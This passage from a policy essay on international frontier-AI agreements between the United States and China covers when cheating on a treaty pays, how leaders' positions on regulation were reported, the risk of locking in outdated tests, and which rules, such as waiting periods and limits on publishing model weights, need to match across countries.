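*China might sign and then cheat.* So might the United States, and each government will worry more about the other. How serious this is depends on how long cheating can stay hidden. Return to the game in which mutual care pays 3 a round, mutual racing 2, and racing against a careful rival 4. If the game lasts N rounds and the victim discovers the cheating after d of them and starts racing too, the cheat earns 4d + 2(N − d), compared with 3N for keeping the agreement. Cheating pays only if

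2d > N,

that is, if it stays hidden for more than half of the time. The victim's response is the only penalty here, so no international court is necessary. The reply fails if a short secret lead could be decisive, and many people in both governments seem to fear exactly that. It is therefore a better defence of agreements on testing and safeguards than of an agreement to stop training, where a hidden violation could be worth much more.

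The American government objects that restraint would cost the country its lead, which Bessent called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two presidents' positions in Shenzhen, but reporters disagree about what Trump told the other leaders there. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says he opposed "globalist" regulation. If he said "globalist", the United States might still accept similar national laws that each country enforces itself, which it would presumably reject if he said "robust".

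Common rules need not shrink a country's lead. If American developers are six months ahead, waiting three months alone would halve their lead, but it would stay at six months if Chinese developers waited too. A joint delay could still shrink the lead if Chinese companies used it to steal American models or copy published research, so it would have to come with better security. Agreements that only require tests would delay developers far less than a pause and raise this problem much less.

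Early rules may lock in bad tests, because international bodies revise their rules slowly. Sixteen years passed between the first Basel Accord and the second, and a test of an AI model can become useless within a year. A treaty could leave the tests out of its main text and let a technical committee replace them. Shipping conventions work somewhat like this, because technical amendments take effect automatically unless enough states object by a deadline. Countries could also keep different tests for the same danger, so that a mistake in one would not mislead everyone. Neither remedy helps if the whole field misunderstands a danger, but separate national rules would not help much either.

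Allies may reject a body that American companies founded and pay for. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no government oversight, even in the United States, while the goal in the September statement is evaluation that countries in every region can trust. Allies therefore have good reason not to accept the Authority's certificates automatically, but they could still use its tests. The government institutes could run the tests themselves, publish any disagreement, and drop tests that proved unreliable. OpenAI's plan is a little easier for allies to accept because it builds on a public body, but an American agency that answers to a president opposed to regulation may not reassure them much.

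The last worry is that common rules will protect established companies. Cohere's chief executive accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel, yet Cohere signed the Paris Declaration alongside two of them. This suggests that some challengers object less to common rules than to rules their rivals write. Belfield adds that rules based on very large training runs would affect only five to ten companies, all of which could afford to comply. Chip controls are more troubling because they could prevent a new company, or a whole country, from ever reaching the frontier, while those already there kept their chips. Many states have the same complaint about the NPT, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Certification would therefore have to be open to any country that met published conditions, and the agency's duty to share benefits would need a real budget.

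### What has to match

Under the race argument, rules need to be identical only where a difference would let a developer gain by being less careful. Waiting periods are the clearest case. If American developers had to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and Chinese developers had to wait 60, the Chinese developers would gain 30 days with each generation, or four months over four generations. Limits on the pace of development therefore have to match almost exactly, and they are the hardest rules to verify.

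Duties should also begin at the same point in every country. If one country's rules applied from a model's first internal use and another's only from its sale, a company could do its riskiest work in the second country. Rules on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models also have to match, since weights published in a single lenient country could be downloaded in all the others.

Safeguards against catastrophic misuse and loss of control need only a common minimum. Countries may exceed it, and they may use different tests as long as the tests are about equally hard to pass. Fines can also differ, because a country that catches more violations can deter them with smaller fines.

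Incident reports need common definitions so that governments can understand one another's warnings, but reporting deadlines can differ, because a company gains little over its rivals by reporting in 15 days instead of three. Countries can also choose between public inspectors and private auditors if both are about equally good at checking. The race-to-the-bottom argument doesn't require common rules on privacy, copyright, children's use of chatbots or ordinary reliability, because most of the harm from weak rules falls on people in the country that sets them.

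Under the race argument, only countries that host a frontier developer, or could soon host one, need to adopt the strictest common rules at once. For now those are mainly the United States and China, and neither signed the September statement or the Paris Declaration.
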